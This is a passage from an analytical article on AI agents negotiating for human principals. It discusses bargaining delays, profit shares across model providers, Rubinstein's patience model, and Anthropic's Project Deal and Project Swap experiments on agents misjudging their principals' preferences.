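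The agents bargained for 2.98 rounds on average, while game theory predicts 1.25 for players who update their beliefs correctly and respond optimally. Under Liang and Xu's discounting, the delay cost 21% to 34% of the largest possible profit. The strongest models took about half a round longer than the weakest. On these averages, the extra time would cancel their advantage only if each round of delay reduced the remaining value by roughly 15%.

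Capability poorly predicted who got more of the profit. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Both sides were equally capable, so the differences between providers must come from something else, such as a tendency to concede in one of the roles. In negotiations between different providers' strongest models, Google's Gemini got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Qwen got 27% as a seller.

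Between models from the same provider, the stronger one did have an advantage. As buyers facing a GPT-5.2 seller, GPT-5.2 got 37.9% and the weaker GPT-5 mini got 35.2%. Project Deal compared only Anthropic's models, so its finding that the stronger model gets better prices may not hold between providers. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) announces another comparison, of five leading models, but doesn't name them or give the results.

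The principals' instructions about patience had the largest effect on the division. Each prompt gave a discount factor, which sets how much value is lost to delay, like δ in the legislative model, and both agents knew both discount factors. The discount factors explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment was designed to produce.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining shows why patience helps. Two agents take turns proposing how to divide a prize, and each offers just enough to stop the other from waiting. If δ₁ is the first proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the other agent's, the first proposer gets

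(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

of the prize. With both factors at 0.8, that is 55.6%. If the first proposer's principal tells its agent to act as if δ₁ were 0.9, and the other side believes this, the share rises to 71.4%. If the other principal does the same, it falls to 52.6%. As with better models, most of the advantage disappears when both sides use it.

Such an instruction doesn't change how much the principal loses from delay. In theory the agents agree immediately, but these models took about three rounds, so a principal whose agent acts more patient than the principal is could lose more from delay than it gains from better terms. Unlike telling an agent to be aggressive, this kind of instruction changes how much the agents believe a later deal is worth, which may be why it had a much larger effect than the instructions in Project Deal.

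### When an agent misreads its principal

In the supply-chain experiment, each prompt contained the formula for the principal's payoff, but an agent that works for a person usually has to learn what that person wants. In Project Deal, one participant's agent correctly guessed his taste but did not know enough about him to avoid buying a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this kind of error, again with the company's own models and employees. Participants in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then negotiated over who would get which book. The participants also ranked ten books, and the experimenters compared these rankings with the agents' rankings.

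The agents' rankings matched their principals' on 61% of pairs of books, while a random ranking would match on 50%. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but across the 45 pairs that ten books form, an agent got about five more right on average than it would have by guessing. If an agent traded one of these books for another it ranked higher, its principal would prefer the original 39% of the time, assuming the pair was typical.

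According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their principals. Better negotiating skill alone can't correct this, because a more skilled agent will work harder to get something its principal may not want.

Anthropic then repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Clubic gives the figures for the 201 participants. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half were also told to try to make sure everyone left with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. But ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher, while Opus scored 0.12 higher than Haiku, on a scale that Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* gives as 0 to 1.

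These scores use Claude's ranking of the books, not the participant's own, so they show that Opus was better at getting what its principal wanted according to Claude's ranking. The two rankings agree on only 61% of pairs, so the benefit to the principals could be much smaller. The same caution applies to the small loss from cooperative instructions.

### What unequal agents could do to a shared project

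None of these experiments included a project that benefits several principals, so applying their results to shared projects requires inference. In a sale, a higher price moves money from one side to the other and leaves the total unchanged. In a budget that can fund both shared and private projects, bargaining skill can also change the total. When B's agent bargained the shared project down from 50 units to 25, B gained 37.5 and A lost 75. If the units are comparable, the total fell from 325 to 287.5. A stronger agent for A would push the shared project towards 100 units and the total towards 400. The shared project's funding could therefore depend on which principal has the better agent.

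Hard bargaining is also riskier when both sides get nothing without a deal, as when A and B each insisted on a different fairness rule. The competition's results on warmth suggest that prompt writers could easily overlook this risk if they look only at the terms of completed deals.

An agent that misreads its principal could give up the shared project entirely. Suppose the agents follow Nash's rule, and A's agent correctly values a unit on A's private project at 2 but underestimates the value of a unit on the shared project, which is really 3. If its estimate is above 1.2, the error is harmless. A's private project still isn't worth funding, and the shared project still gets 83.3 units because the split under Nash's rule doesn't depend on the scale of A's payoffs.

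At exactly 1.2, spending a unit on the shared project seems no better than splitting it between the private projects. If A's project gets 0.6 and B's gets 0.4, A receives 1.2 and B receives 1, the same as from the shared project. Below 1.2, the agents drop the shared project and give each private project 50 units. A's true payoff falls from 250 to 100. B gets 125 either way, so B's agent has no reason to point out the mistake.

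A's principal might not notice either. If A values the shared project at 0.5 per unit, it will report a deal worth 100 and estimate that 83.3 units for the shared project would have been worth only 41.7. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models, but a check that used A's own estimates would miss this error.

Agents could avoid some of these errors by consulting the people they represent. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how they represent clients and is working out when an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. The company has also considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Realtid reports that the Project Swap researchers suggest certifying agents and testing whether they have understood their clients.

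In the compute example, A's agent would only need to ask whether its principal would rather have a unit spent on the shared project or on the private one. From the answer, the agent would learn that the shared project is worth more than 2 per unit, and it would not need the exact figure under Nash's rule.
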